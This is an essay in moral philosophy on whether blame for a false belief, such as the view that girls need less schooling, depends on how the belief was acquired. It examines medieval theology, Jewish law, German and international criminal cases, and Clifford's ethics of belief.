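# Inherited and Chosen Beliefs: Whether Blame Should Follow Where a Belief Came From or What It Says

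## What is the difference between an inherited belief and a chosen one?

The ethics of belief is the branch of philosophy that studies when people deserve praise or blame for their beliefs. One of its problems involves people who hold the same false and harmful belief but acquired or kept it in different ways. Religious and secular laws have at times treated such people differently, and philosophers disagree about whether they should. The dispute concerns a belief's provenance and its content. Provenance is how a person acquired the belief and has kept it. Content is what the person believes, regardless of who believes it or why.

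Two fathers both believe that daughters need less schooling than sons. The first, the unquestioning father, absorbed the view at home as a child and has never considered the matter. His is a default belief, one taken from family or culture and never examined. The second, the informed father, has heard the case against the view, perhaps from a teacher who told him what girls in the district had gone on to do with a full education. He has an examined belief, because he weighed it against alternatives he knows about and kept it. He may well have inherited it too, which is a first sign that "inherited or chosen" covers more than one distinction.

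### Four parts of provenance

The everyday contrast between inherited and chosen beliefs combines four separate questions: how a person acquired a belief, whether they ever examined it, whether better alternatives were available to them, and whether they endorse it, meaning that they accept it as their own on reflection. The answers often go together, but they don't have to.

Whether a belief was inherited doesn't determine how carefully it has been examined. A woman who grows up in a pacifist family may study the arguments for just wars at university and remain a pacifist. A man of forty may hear a stranger on a train say that left-handed people are bad with money and believe it because he likes the sound of it. He acquired his belief as an adult, without family pressure, but has given it less thought than she has given hers. Examining a belief is also different from having access to alternatives.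 A villager may think hard about his view and compare it with the only rival he has heard of, which happens to be worse, while a city dweller who lives opposite a good library never looks anything up. A person can also hold a belief without endorsing it, like someone who is dismayed to notice that he still trusts a woman's technical advice less than a man's and wants to be rid of the attitude. And a person can embrace a belief as part of who he is without ever having compared it with anything.

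A person's reasons for a belief can also change while its content stays the same. In *Some Metaphysical Implications of a Credible Ethics of Belief*, Nottelmann and Peels describe a small boy who believes out of sheer admiration that his father is the strongest man in the world. Later he believes it because he has watched his father win an international strongman contest. They hold that the older boy has a new belief, in one sense of the word, because the history of the old one no longer bears on whether he deserves praise or blame.

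Nottelmann and Peels argue that part of a belief's history is essential to its being that particular belief. They imagine a bigot who concludes, out of prejudice alone, that one ethnic group commits more crimes than another. A radio is playing in the background. Had she not jumped to her conclusion, she would have listened to the programme, heard a reliable criminologist give evidence for the same claim, and believed him. She would have come to believe the claim either way. If people are to blame only for what they could have avoided, it seems to follow that she is blameless, which Nottelmann and Peels find plainly false. They answer that she is to blame for the particular belief she formed out of prejudice, which she could have avoided. One could instead drop the requirement of avoidability. They think this would give up too much, since the requirement rests on a general idea of fairness,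 and their argument depends on that judgement.

If they are right, the two fathers hold different beliefs with the same content. We can call the informed father's belief "examined" without knowing why he now holds it. He may have listened to the teacher's argument, found what he took to be an answer, and now hold his view because of that answer. Or the argument may have made no difference, so that he holds the view exactly as he did when he was ten.

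### Beliefs that nobody is thinking about

Believing something here means, roughly, thinking it is true. Philosophers distinguish this from acceptance, which is taking something for granted in one's reasoning and conduct. A third father might think that girls need as much schooling as boys but still go along with the village elders to keep the peace. He accepts the elders' view without believing it. People can decide to accept something, much as they can decide to act.

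If the unquestioning father has never considered the matter, he may not have a belief about it at all. A few philosophers, including R. B. Braithwaite, have held that all beliefs are occurrent, meaning conscious at the time. Nottelmann and Peels recognise two further kinds. A dormant belief is one that a person has actively considered in the past and has taken to be true ever since, whether or not it is now on their mind. A tacit belief is one that they have never considered but clearly hold. For example, almost everyone tacitly believes that they are less than five hundred feet tall. Peels proposed a test for tacit belief in other work. From the person's own point of view, the proposition must follow obviously from other things they believe, and they would normally agree with it if the question came up.

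A father who has never questioned whether girls need less school can still believe that they do. If he heard his grandmother say so when he was a boy and agreed, his belief is dormant. If the question never arose, but he believes that a woman's life is in the house and that school is for work outside it, his belief is tacit.

Having a belief is different from deserving blame in connection with it. Nottelmann and Peels link the two with the story of a minister of defence. A committee has investigated large-scale fraud in the army and given him a long report, but he spends his time on the beach and reads none of it. As a result, he holds false beliefs about the army, though he might even have good evidence for them as long as he hasn't read the report. He seems blameworthy for these beliefs because he had an obligation to read the report and could easily have done so.

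When he left for the beach, he may have been thinking that he ought to stay and read the report. That would be clear-eyed akrasia, doing something while fully aware that one should not. Many philosophers consider it rare, so it cannot explain why blameworthy beliefs are common. Or he may not have known that he ought to read the report. Then he is to blame only if he is to blame for not knowing, which requires some earlier failure, and the same question arises about that failure, and so on without end. Nottelmann and Peels conclude that in the ordinary case his belief is dormant, meaning that he believes he ought to read the report but is not thinking about it. This also covers the version in which a colleague reminds him repeatedly and he forgets on the way home.

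They add that the fact that he *would* have agreed had he considered the matter is not enough to blame him. The logician Gottlob Frege would have seen the contradiction in one of his basic laws if he had considered the counterexample that Bertrand Russell later found, and nobody blames Frege on that ground alone.

In the last version of the story, the minister takes the day off to go to the beach. He thinks this is perfectly fine, though he has never asked himself whether it is. Nottelmann and Peels say that in this case he is blameworthy because of his tacit belief.

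This version is the closest to the case of the unquestioning father, but also the least secure. Nottelmann and Peels assume that the minister should not have had his tacit belief. They do not explain what he did wrong in coming to have it, and the regress could start again there. The minister also holds an office with known duties, and someone has given him a report. That may explain much of the readiness to blame him, and the unquestioning father has no such report. Some philosophers, such as Robert Audi, do not recognise tacit beliefs, and Levy (2018) doubts that beliefs which exist only as dispositions can make anyone responsible. Still, as in the story, someone who never thought about a question may have a belief about it anyway, and not having thought about it does not always excuse them.

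### Wrong and blameworthy

A nurse who injects the wrong drug because a supplier mislabelled the bottle does something wrong but deserves no blame. Blame is a response to the person, and whether the act was permissible is a separate question. Hieronymi (2008) notes in *Responsibility for Believing* that people can innocently do what is impermissible, and can also do what is permissible from blameworthy motives.

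The same holds for beliefs. If a belief is false, badly supported and unjust to the people it concerns, its holder may or may not be blameworthy. William Alston, however, counted anyone who does something forbidden as blameworthy for it. The course notes *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 2* (2011) object that most theorists reject this. Whether a belief fits the evidence is also separate from whether its holder is to blame. Feldman and Conee (1985) argue in *Evidentialism* that one can evaluate a belief by its fit with the evidence even if the believer has no voluntary control over it. So a critic may call the fathers' shared view unjustified without claiming that either of them could have helped holding it.

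Blaming someone for a belief is different from blaming them for an action. One father may take his daughter out of school at twelve, while another who shares his opinion keeps his daughter in school because the law requires it. If the second father is to blame for anything here, it is only for his belief. Yet, as Peels points out in *Should We Act on our Beliefs?*, blame for actions seems to depend on blame for beliefs. People generally ought to act in line with what they believe, and acting against one's own judgement is a fault. The first father thinks he is treating his daughter properly. If he is in no way responsible for thinking so, it is hard to see how he can be responsible for acting on it. There is a large dispute over whether such moral ignorance excuses people.

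### The problem of control

People are usually responsible only for what they can control, and they do not seem to control their beliefs in the way they control their speech or spending. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024) names Alston as the best-known defender of the view that people are psychologically unable to believe at will. He began his 1988 argument by asking whether readers could start believing, right now, that the United States is still a British colony if someone offered them $500,000,000 and they cared far more about the money than about the truth. Alston thought it clear that he could not, and he doubted that anyone could.

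Alston considered the kinds of control that people have over other things. They can do some things directly, such as raising an arm. They can do others at once by doing something else, such as lighting a room by pressing a switch. Still others, such as running a marathon, take long preparation. Alston argued that people have too little control of any of these kinds over their beliefs to support talk of duties to believe. Richard Feldman observed an odd exception, which is that you can control your belief about whether your office lights are on by switching them on or off. But neither father can change his mind about daughters by changing what daughters need. Alston did accept that people influence their beliefs through what they read, whom they spend time with and how carefully they think, often without aiming at any particular conclusion.

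Bernard Williams gave a deeper reason for the same result. To believe something is to take it to be true. If I could believe at will, I could acquire a belief whether or not it was true, and I would know that I could. I could not then regard that belief as my view of how things are. The course notes question several steps in this argument, including the assumption that a person must know of every ability they have.

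Some philosophers resist the conclusion. Carl Ginet described a juror who decides to believe that the defendant is guilty when the evidence does not compel either verdict. Alston would answer that the juror is either following what seems the better evidence or merely accepting a verdict as a basis for action. Sharon Ryan replied differently, arguing that nobody thinks a driver is not driving freely just because she cannot bring herself to run down a mother and child for a million dollars. This is a good objection to the argument from the bribe, but it does not show that people choose their beliefs. Even on Ginet's view, people can choose what to believe only when the evidence looks open to them, and a man who finds it obvious that girls need less school is not in that position.

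So a "chosen" belief cannot be one that a person simply picked. The informed father listened to the teacher and was not persuaded; he did not select one of two beliefs. If the origin of his belief affects what he deserves, it must be because of what he did before and after the conversation, or because of what others can learn about him from his response. These are roughly the two main answers to the problem of doxastic control, the power a person has over what they believe.

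Peels bases his answer on the influence people have over their beliefs. In an interview for the Evangelical Philosophical Society's *What is "Responsible Belief"?* (2017), he accepted Alston's conclusion that there are no obligations to hold particular beliefs. He argued that people do have obligations to act in ways that affect their beliefs, such as gathering more evidence, becoming more open-minded, and reasoning better. They are directly responsible for those actions and derivatively responsible for the beliefs that result. *Differential Derivative Responsibility* (2018), a reply to Peels, illustrates this with a hospital worker who could have refilled the oxygen bottles. The patient lives if he refills them and dies if he does not, so his responsibility for the death derives from his responsibility for refilling them. On Peels's account, a person believes responsibly if they had control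 over factors that influenced the belief and either broke no intellectual obligation in coming to hold it or had an excuse. Someone indoctrinated so thoroughly that they could not have changed their view has such an excuse.

For the unquestioning father, much depends on whether he had a duty of inquiry, an obligation to ask, check or reflect, and whether he could have met it. This raises the minister's regress again. Björnsson, reviewing Peels's book *Responsible Belief*, reports that Peels traces every blameworthy belief to a moment when the person acted against their own view of what they ought to do. Peels thinks such moments are common because that view is often dormant or tacit. A father who never had any idea that the matter needed looking into would escape blame if his ignorance was itself blameless.

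Kalis and Schaubroeck (2018), in *Control over Our Beliefs?*, doubt that this is blame for a belief at all. If a prime minister should have ordered an investigation and did not, she can be blamed for that, but they see no reason to also blame her for believing that all is well. It is also not enough that some other action would have changed her belief. Suppose that ordering orange juice instead of coffee that morning would have led her, by accident, to proof of the fraud. Nobody would say that she should therefore have known about it. Peels can reply that ordering juice is not an intellectual obligation, which seems right, but this does not explain why blame for failing to investigate should extend to the belief.

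Their other example is harder for Peels. They say people blame Holocaust deniers mainly for not accepting the evidence in front of them, and only secondarily, if at all, for an earlier failure to look. The informed father is similar, because the teacher has already done the inquiry for him. Peels could say the man ought to have cultivated open-mindedness over the years, but most people would locate the fault in the conversation itself. Björnsson makes a related point with a chess player who blames herself for a bad move because the bad judgement was her own, even if she hadn't skipped any practice.

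Hieronymi rejects the assumption behind the problem, that people are responsible only for what is voluntary. She calls an activity voluntary if a person can do it by deciding to, for any reason that seems to make it worth doing. Believing is not voluntary in this sense, because to believe something is to have settled whether it is true, and a reason for thinking that a belief would be pleasant or profitable is not a reason for thinking it true. But a belief is a person's own answer to a question, so others can ask for the reasons behind it. Hieronymi calls this being answerable. People are also answerable for intentions, resentment and gratitude, which they likewise cannot adopt for reasons that they think show only that the attitude would be good to have. On her view, such attitudes make up the quality of a person's will, or how much they care about what matters morally, which is what people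 respond to when they praise or blame.

On Hieronymi's account, someone who asks the unquestioning father why he believes that girls need less school is asking for his reasons, not for how he came to believe it. "My parents thought so" may be an honest history, but it gives a reason only if he means that his parents were likely to be right. He might say that he has no reason, which is still an answer, just as "none" answers someone who asks how much money you have in your pocket. He is answerable even if he never deliberated, because Hieronymi holds that a person can settle a question without consciously considering it. Both fathers are therefore open to assessment, but the assessment may differ. A view that a man has simply taken over from people he trusted may reveal less about how much he cares for his daughter than one he keeps after learning what she loses because of it.

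Kalis and Schaubroeck side with Hieronymi. They cite Matthew Boyle, who says that people exercise control over their beliefs in holding them, and that this control consists of endorsing what they believe. The unquestioning father also endorses his view in this thin sense, but not in the fuller sense of stepping back and accepting it as his own. In *Attitudinal Control*, McHugh likewise describes a form of control that people exercise when they revise a belief directly for reasons, without an intervening act of will.

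Peels argues against all such views by imagining creatures that form much the same beliefs as we do from the same experiences, but cannot gather evidence, improve their thinking or otherwise influence what they believe. He expects readers to agree that these creatures would not be responsible for their beliefs. Kalis and Schaubroeck are inclined to agree, but because the creatures register changes as a thermostat registers temperature, and do not treat anything *as* a reason. That reply works only if there is a way to distinguish treating something as a reason from merely registering a change. The informed father has heard reasons, and people can ask what he made of them. There is much less evidence about the unquestioning father until somebody puts the case to him.

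## How have religious and secular laws treated people raised in error?

Religious authorities and judges have had to decide how to treat people who grew up believing something false. One early rule comes from a letter that Augustine, the bishop of Hippo in Roman North Africa, wrote to a group of Donatists in 397. Their church had split from the Catholics some eighty years earlier over the ordination of a bishop of Carthage, and by Augustine's time many Donatists had grown up in it.

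The apostle Paul told Christians to reject a heretic after a first and second admonition. Augustine wrote in *Letter 43* that a person who holds a false doctrine is not a heretic if he does not defend it with "passionate obstinacy", is anxiously seeking the truth, and is ready to accept correction when he finds it. He thought this especially true of people who had not devised the error themselves but had inherited it from parents who had gone astray. Inheriting the error therefore strengthens a person's case, but it is not enough by itself and, since Augustine wrote "especially", does not seem to be required.

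Augustine told his readers that he believed they met these conditions. They relied on a council of about seventy African bishops, which had condemned Caecilian, the bishop of Carthage, in his absence. During a visit to their town, Augustine had sent for official records showing that later judges, including the emperor Constantine, had cleared Caecilian, and the group had spent a day hearing them read aloud. Augustine called the matter "clear as day". If he was right, people who still refused to change their minds would begin to look obstinate, and having Donatist parents would no longer excuse them.

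The unquestioning father fits these conditions badly. He is not obstinate, since nobody has challenged him, but he is not seeking the truth either. Augustine was writing to people already in the dispute, and he did not say how to judge someone who had never entered it. The informed father may have listened honestly to the teacher and found the case weak, which would look much like obstinacy to an observer. Augustine, himself a party to the dispute, could tell honest disagreement from obstinacy only by relying on his own opinion of the evidence.

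### Aquinas on obstinacy and ignorance

The word "heresy" comes from a Greek word for choice, and the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas built his account on that etymology. In *Question 11. Heresy*, part of his *Summa Theologiae*, he described a heretic as someone who means to follow Christ but chooses "the suggestions of his own mind" over what Christ taught. He quoted Augustine's conditions in a version that does not mention the parents. People who hold a false opinion without obstinacy and are ready to correct it are not heretics, because they have not chosen against the Church's teaching. Augustine and Jerome could therefore disagree without heresy on religious questions the Church had not settled, but anyone who obstinately denied a doctrine after the Church had defined it would be a heretic.

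Aquinas judged people in error by how they responded to correction, regardless of who had taught them the error. If they remained stubborn after two admonitions, the Church would excommunicate them and hand them over to the secular authorities for execution. He held in *Part 2-2, Question 10* that people who had never heard of Christianity were not guilty of the sin of unbelief, although he thought they would be damned for other sins, which cannot be forgiven without faith. John Milton later called a man "a heretic in the truth" if he believed even true things only on his pastor's word.

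Aquinas's general account of ignorance is more useful for considering the two fathers, because it does not depend on a church's authority. In *Whether ignorance causes involuntariness*, he sorted cases by how a person's ignorance relates to their will. An archer takes proper precautions, shoots, and kills a passer-by he had no way of knowing about. He would not have shot had he known, so his act is involuntary. A hunter who wants his enemy dead shoots at what he takes for a stag and kills the enemy. His ignorance does not make the killing involuntary in the same way, because he would gladly have done it knowingly.

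Ignorance can also be voluntary. A person may neglect to learn what they can and ought to know, or may want not to know, either to have an excuse or to avoid being held back. Aquinas called the second kind affected ignorance, a term Michele Moody-Adams has since applied to people who decline to question their own culture's practices.

Aquinas assigned different degrees of blame to these cases in another part of *The Summa Theologica* (1947 edition). Ignorance that no amount of study could overcome is no sin, and it fully excuses an act the person would otherwise have refused to do. Ignorance through negligence only makes the act less sinful, because the person does not directly consent to doing wrong. Affected ignorance tends to make the act more sinful, because the person chooses to stay ignorant in order to sin more freely. A third father might leave the room whenever the teacher arrives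 with figures about girls' schooling, because he doesn't want a reason to pay the fees. On Aquinas's account, having heard less of the case than the informed father does not reduce his blame.

Aquinas set a further limit on the excuse in *Summa Theologiae 1-2, q. 19, aa. 5-6*. He thought that going against one's conscience is always bad, even if it is mistaken, but that following a mistaken conscience can be bad too. A man who sleeps with another man's wife because he believes he is obliged to has no excuse, since he ought to know God's law. If he mistakes her for his own wife, he is excused, provided he was not negligent, because he is wrong only about a circumstance.

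Aquinas denied that the first man would sin whatever he did, since the man could give up his mistake. This assumes that people can learn the general principles of right that they are bound to know. Aquinas also said that nobody sins by failing to know what they cannot know. If an upbringing could make a moral principle impossible for someone to learn, that remark would seem to excuse them, whatever Aquinas thought about the adulterer.

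It is hard to say which of Aquinas's two examples the fathers' belief more closely resembles. If they are wrong about what girls go on to do with an education, their mistake is closer to that of the man who mistakes another woman for his wife. If they think a daughter's interests count for less than a son's, they are ignorant of something Aquinas would have expected everyone to know. Many people who say that girls need less school probably believe some of each.

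### The captured infant

Jewish law considers the case of the captured infant, or *tinok shenishbah*, a Jewish child who grows up as a captive among Gentiles and never hears of the Sabbath. In the tractate on the Sabbath, the rabbis of the *Babylonian Talmud* disagreed about whether such a person who has worked on the Sabbath owes a sin offering, the sacrifice for breaking the law unwittingly. Rab and Samuel held that he does, just like somebody who once knew the law and forgot it, while Rabbi Yohanan and Resh Lakish held that he owes nothing.

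Yohanan and Resh Lakish could appeal to an older argument by Monabaz. Scripture calls both deliberate and unwitting offenders sinners. Monabaz reasoned that since a deliberate offender knows the act is forbidden, an unwitting offender must at least have known it at some time. Rabbi Akiva objected that if the cases were so alike, the unwitting offender would have to know it at the moment of acting. Monabaz accepted this, and Akiva answered that the offence would then be deliberate. The objection weakens the analogy, but it does not show that someone who never knew the law should owe anything. The Talmud also gives Monabaz a scriptural argument, based on two neighbouring verses in the Book of Numbers.

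Even under the stricter view, a person who was completely ignorant owed fewer offerings than one who was partly ignorant, because the number of offerings depended on how many things he did not know. Someone who knew about the Sabbath but lost track of the days owed an offering for each Sabbath he broke. Someone who knew what day it was but not which kinds of work were forbidden owed one for each kind he did. The captured infant lacked only one fact, that the Sabbath exists, so he owed one offering for all his years of work.

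Washofsky frames the dispute as whether the captured infant is a *shogeg*, who sins unintentionally and must atone, or an *anus*, whom somebody else has forced to sin and who bears no guilt. The first status reduces liability, while the second is a full excuse. In *Narratives of Enlightenment*, Washofsky writes that the accepted ruling treats the captured infant as a *shogeg*, and that the Talmud never applied the captured-infant category to actual people.

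Maimonides, the jurist and philosopher who died in 1204, did apply it. Egypt had a community of Karaites, Jews who accept the written Torah but reject the Oral Law, the rabbinic tradition that explains it. In a chapter of his law code headed *The Rebellious Elder*, Maimonides condemned people who deny the Oral Law through their own reasoning, as the founders of such sects did. He ruled that anyone may kill them without witnesses, a warning or a trial. But he compared their children and grandchildren to the captured infant, because they act as if under compulsion, and said other Jews should draw them back "with words of peace".

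Here the same denial makes one person liable to death and leaves another blameless, depending only on where it came from. Maimonides also extended the excuse further than Augustine did. A Karaite who later learns that he is a Jew and meets other Jews and their religion still counts as coerced because, in Steve Greenberg's translation on Sefaria, "he was reared in their erroneous ways". Augustine limited the excuse according to what a person does once he has met the other side. Maimonides seems to have thought that upbringing also governs how a person is able to understand the other side.

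In calling the Karaite "coerced", Maimonides compared the power of an upbringing to the power of a threat, and the comparison may be too generous. A person under ordinary duress knows what they are doing and would rather not do it, but gives in to a threat. Nobody threatens the Karaite, who keeps his parents' customs willingly. A man who gives in to a threat usually stops when the threat is gone, while the Karaite may keep his customs even after he moves near a rabbi. One could reply that this shows how much stronger an upbringing is than a threat.

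Maimonides wrote of hearing about Jews and seeing them, which falls well short of hearing their arguments. Later rabbis disagreed about how much this mattered. *Who Is Considered a Tinok She'Nishba*, a digest of their rulings, includes the opinion of the Rashbash, a fifteenth-century rabbi. He suggested that Maimonides meant someone who has seen the rival teaching without anyone bringing him to understand that it is true. Such a person trusts his parents and assumes they would not want him to believe something false. If he comes to see the truth and still does not return, he is no longer acting under compulsion.

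The Radbaz, a sixteenth-century authority in Egypt, thought that the Karaites of his own day had lost the excuse of their upbringing. Rabbis urged them every day to believe in the Oral Law, he wrote, and they answered with abuse. Maimonides had advised against being quick to kill Karaites, and the Radbaz inferred that killing them was permitted once they had ignored a warning. Elijah Mizrachi rejected this inference, arguing that if a Karaite is like the captured infant, he is not liable at all, even if he does not want to repent.

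In the twentieth century the Hazon Ish took a position closer to Augustine's. He presumed that people raised in error would return if someone informed them and made a proper effort to persuade them, and he held that the excuse ends if they still refuse. Judges were to decide how much effort was proper. But he also cited the view that nobody now knows how to rebuke people properly, so even the wicked should be loved as if they had not yet been rebuked. In practice this could make the excuse last indefinitely. It also shifts some of the responsibility for failed persuasion from the listener to the persuader, which would help the informed father somewhat if his teacher had argued badly.

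### Unavoidable mistakes in German law

Modern criminal courts punish acts, so they usually ask about a belief only when a defendant offers it as an excuse. Until the mid-twentieth century, German courts generally gave no weight to a defendant's mistake about what the criminal law forbade. The Federal Court of Justice changed this on 18 March 1952, in the case of a lawyer who had unlawfully pressured a client to pay him. It held that a person who does not realise an act is unlawful goes free if the mistake was unavoidable. If the mistake was avoidable, the person is still guilty, but the court may reduce the sentence. A mistake counts as avoidable if the defendant could have recognised the wrong through a proper effort of conscience.

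This is now section 17 of the German Criminal Code, which the compilation *Mistake of law* presents in English alongside international law. Article 21 of the *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937) is similar, except that Swiss courts must reduce the sentence for an avoidable mistake, while German courts may choose whether to. In both countries, the excuse depends on whether the defendant knew the act was unlawful. A father who knows that the law requires him to send his daughter to school is not excused because he sincerely thinks the law is wrong.

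The rule resembles Aquinas's treatment of ignorance in that it fully excuses mistakes a person could not have avoided and may partly excuse others. A defendant's upbringing can matter only as a reason why they could not have known better, so having inherited a belief is not a defence by itself.

German courts had to consider upbringing directly after reunification, when prosecutors charged former East German border guards with shooting people at the border. Much of the law in these trials concerned orders. A guard who followed an order was guilty only if he realised he was committing a crime, or if this was obvious from the circumstances he knew. This rule is more lenient than section 17, because it is not enough that the guard could have worked out that he was doing wrong. The wrong has to be beyond all doubt, and a subordinate has no duty to check whether his orders are lawful.

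In one case, from September 1950, a man who lived in West Germany had crossed the border without permission and was cycling to visit his mother. Two guards called on him to stop and fired warning shots, but he sped up. One guard, who was twenty-one, aimed at the lower part of the bicycle from about 150 metres and killed him. Fifty years later a regional court gave the guard a suspended sentence of ten months for causing bodily harm resulting in death. The Federal Court of Justice acquitted him (BGH, 2000).

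The judges doubted whether the shooting had been unlawful, but held that the guard was excused anyway because he had acted on orders. The decisive point in his favour was that he had accepted the risk of injuring the man but not of killing him. They also considered his upbringing, in a broad sense. He was a young man who had returned from a prisoner-of-war camp and had since been shaped by life in the Soviet zone and East Germany. Shortly before the shooting, his superiors had arrested him for taking pity on another border crosser and letting him go. The regional court thought this might have helped him see that shooting was wrong, but the BGH disagreed.

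The judges excused him because he had not recognised that firing was a crime, and because this was not obvious to him given the circumstances he knew and what his life had taught him so far. They did not find that he had fired out of fear of another arrest, so the excuse was not duress.

In a leading judgment of November 1992, Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the convictions of two East German border guards who had shot dead a twenty-year-old climbing the Berlin Wall with a ladder. The judges accepted that East Germany had indoctrinated its soldiers. But they held that killing an unarmed fugitive with sustained fire was so terrible, and so far beyond any reasonable justification, that even an indoctrinated person could see it was wrong. Both guards received suspended sentences of less than two years, partly because they were at the bottom of the military hierarchy.

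So the court let indoctrination excuse a mistaken belief about shooting to stop someone, but not about shooting to kill. This limit depends on the content of the belief, and it is less clear whether it also reflects a finding about what these two young men could recognise as wrong. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld convictions of this kind in 1996, but warned judges against inferring that a wrong was obvious to a soldier merely because it was grave. Judges had to explain why the particular soldier, with his upbringing and indoctrination, could recognise the wrong beyond doubt.

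### Dominic Ongwen

The International Criminal Court excuses fewer mistakes about the law. Article 32 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, does not excuse defendants for not knowing that a type of conduct is a crime under the treaty. It makes exceptions when the mistake means that the defendant lacked the state of mind the crime requires, and for some people who acted on orders. Outside these exceptions, a defendant raised among criminals needs a different defence.

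Dominic Ongwen was about nine when the Lord's Resistance Army, Joseph Kony's rebel group in northern Uganda, abducted him on his way to school. He grew up in the group and rose to command a brigade. In February 2021 the International Criminal Court convicted him on 61 counts of war crimes and crimes against humanity, committed as an adult between 2002 and 2005. His crimes included murder, torture, forced marriage and conscripting children under fifteen, much as the group had conscripted him.

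Ongwen's lawyers argued that he had a mental illness that destroyed his capacity to understand or control what he was doing. They also pleaded duress, which under the Rome Statute requires a threat of imminent death or of serious bodily harm. The judges rejected both defences. On duress, they found that he had sometimes disregarded Kony's orders without being punished, and that he had passed up chances to escape when other commanders had taken them. The defence also relied on the belief that Kony had spiritual powers. The judges accepted that young abductees often believed this, but found that the belief tended to fade in people who stayed for years.

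At sentencing, the judges did give weight to his abduction and to what he had suffered as a boy in the group, although they still refused to count duress or diminished mental capacity in his favour. In May 2021 they sentenced him to 25 years in prison rather than life. One of the three judges would have given him 30 years, the longest fixed term available. The appeals judges upheld the verdict and the sentence in December 2022.

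The judges seem to have reduced his sentence because they thought someone who had suffered so much should be punished less for what he knowingly did later. They did not find that his upbringing had kept him from knowing that it was wrong to murder civilians and enslave girls.

Ongwen was a captured child in a far more literal sense than any Karaite, but the court showed him much less leniency than Maimonides was willing to show the Karaites. This is partly because Ongwen ordered attacks on refugee camps, while the Karaites rejected a religious tradition. It is also partly because the judges had years of evidence about what he did when he had a choice, whereas Maimonides was writing about a whole community and did not examine individuals.

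### Desert and the needs of a community

Some of these rules make more sense as deterrents than as judgments of what wrongdoers deserve. The rebellious elder after whom Maimonides's chapter is named is an ordained sage who accepts the Oral Law but disputes a ruling by the supreme court in Jerusalem. He may have reasoned as carefully as the judges and received his tradition as faithfully as they did. If he acts on his view or tells others to, he must die, and the court may not spare him even if it wants to. Maimonides explained that sparing him would cause disputes to multiply in Israel. The execution takes place at a pilgrimage festival so that everyone will hear of it and be afraid.

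The elder escapes execution if he goes home and teaches his opinion without telling anyone to act on it. An unqualified student also escapes execution, even if he tells people to act on a wrong ruling. The student has probably thought less about the question and may well be more at fault for ruling on it, but he is less of a threat to the court's authority.

Aquinas thought that when heretics repented and then relapsed, the Church should let them do penance but should not save them from execution, because they might spread their heresy and because sparing them would make heresy look safe. He admitted that some of them might be sincere. But he wrote that the Church, unlike God, cannot read hearts, so it presumes that a person who has relapsed once is insincere when repenting again. In his discussion of ignorance, he mentioned an ancient law that punished drunk people more severely than sober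 people for assault. He thought that drunkenness lessened the guilt of the assault itself, and suggested that the lawgiver may have been thinking of expediency, since drunk people do more harm.

A community's needs can also make a rule more lenient. Washofsky points out that Maimonides combined the two sides of the Talmudic dispute. He kept the example of the captured infant but treated the infant as coerced, although the accepted ruling treated him as an unintentional sinner. Maimonides wanted peaceful relations with Egypt's Karaites and hoped they might return. Washofsky argues that Maimonides could not have justified this policy in law without comparing them to the infant, but allows that the comparison may be a legal fiction. The Karaites may still have been blameless, but Maimonides had another reason to say so.

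Postwar German courts showed a less attractive kind of leniency. Tonio Walter, in his foreword to Stopp's *Hans Welzel und der Nationalsozialismus* (2018), writes that courts have hardly ever accepted a mistake about the law as unavoidable or reduced a sentence because of one. The great exception, he writes, was the trials of Nazi criminals. The defendants usually claimed that they had believed their conduct lawful because they were following orders and regulations, and after 1952 the courts treated this plea with astonishing generosity. If Walter is right, judges applied the same test much more leniently to Nazi criminals than to ordinary defendants, though it is hard to believe that men who had taken part in mass murder were less able to see that they were doing wrong.

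The twentieth-century American rabbi Moshe Feinstein accepted in a ruling that Conservative Jews, whom he regarded as deniers of parts of the Torah, might be like captured infants, misled by their fathers and their surroundings, and that the old penalties therefore did not apply to them. He still told Orthodox Jews to keep their distance and not to hold prayers in a Conservative synagogue, even in a separate room.

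## Is a belief blameworthy because of how it was acquired?

Maimonides thought the founders of the Karaite sect deserved death for their belief, but he excused Karaites who were raised to hold it. The English mathematician W. K. Clifford gave a belief's origin a much larger role in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), arguing that it decides whether the belief is wrong to hold, even if the belief is true.

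### The shipowner

A shipowner is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The ship is old and badly built, and has often needed repairs. He has begun to doubt that it is seaworthy, which makes him unhappy because an overhaul would be expensive. He tells himself that the ship has survived many storms, that Providence will surely protect these families, and that it would be ungenerous to suspect the builders. Eventually he sincerely believes the ship is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

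Clifford held the shipowner guilty of the deaths. He thought sincerity was no defence, because the owner had reached his conviction by stifling his doubts and had "no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". The owner would be just as guilty, Clifford thought, if the ship had completed this voyage and many others, though nobody would have found him out. He wrote that right and wrong concern "the origin of his belief, not the matter of it".

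In both endings of the story, the shipowner believes that his ship is sound, and only the truth of the belief changes. The comparison suggests that being right by luck does not make him innocent, which is plausible, since people think much the same about a drunk driver who happens to get home safely. But it doesn't show whether the content of a belief matters. Testing that would require keeping the self-deception and changing what he believes. Suppose he uses the same tricks to convince himself that his late father was a fine sailor. He has been just as dishonest with himself, but few people would think him nearly as bad.

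Clifford's second example has the same gap. Some islanders accuse the followers of a minority religion of stealing children to teach them its doctrines. A commission finds that the accused are innocent and that the accusers could easily have discovered this. Clifford thought the accusers would have been no less guilty if a better investigation had later proved them right. Again, he varied the truth of the belief but not its content. He did not ask how harshly we would judge islanders who believed, just as carelessly, that their neighbours were secretly generous to the poor.

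One might also object that the owner's fault was letting the ship sail, whatever he believed. Clifford accepted part of this, because even a man who cannot shake off a conviction can have his ship inspected. But he thought that anyone who already believes the ship is sound, or wants to believe it, will inspect it less fairly than someone in real doubt.

### Beliefs taught in childhood

Clifford thought that a belief's origin includes what a person does after first coming to hold it. He imagined a man with a belief that "he was taught in childhood or persuaded of afterwards". The man pushes away any doubts, deliberately avoids books and people that might raise them, and regards awkward questions as impious. Clifford called such a life "one long sin against mankind". He treated childhood teaching and adult persuasion alike, so he condemned the man for how he keeps his belief. As the Stanford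 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* explains, Clifford thought people had duties over time to gather evidence, stay open to more of it, and consider what others offer.

The father who leaves the room when the teacher arrives with her figures clearly breaks these duties. The unquestioning father does not obviously break them, because he has had no doubts to push away and has avoided nobody. The informed father heard the teacher out, so whether he broke them depends on what he did with any doubts she raised.

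But Clifford also laid down a much stricter rule, that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe something without enough evidence. He said that everyone has a duty to question everything they believe. If a busy man says he has no time to study a subject, Clifford answers that he should have no time to believe anything about it either. The unquestioning father is at fault by this standard, even if nothing has ever prompted him to think about girls' schooling.

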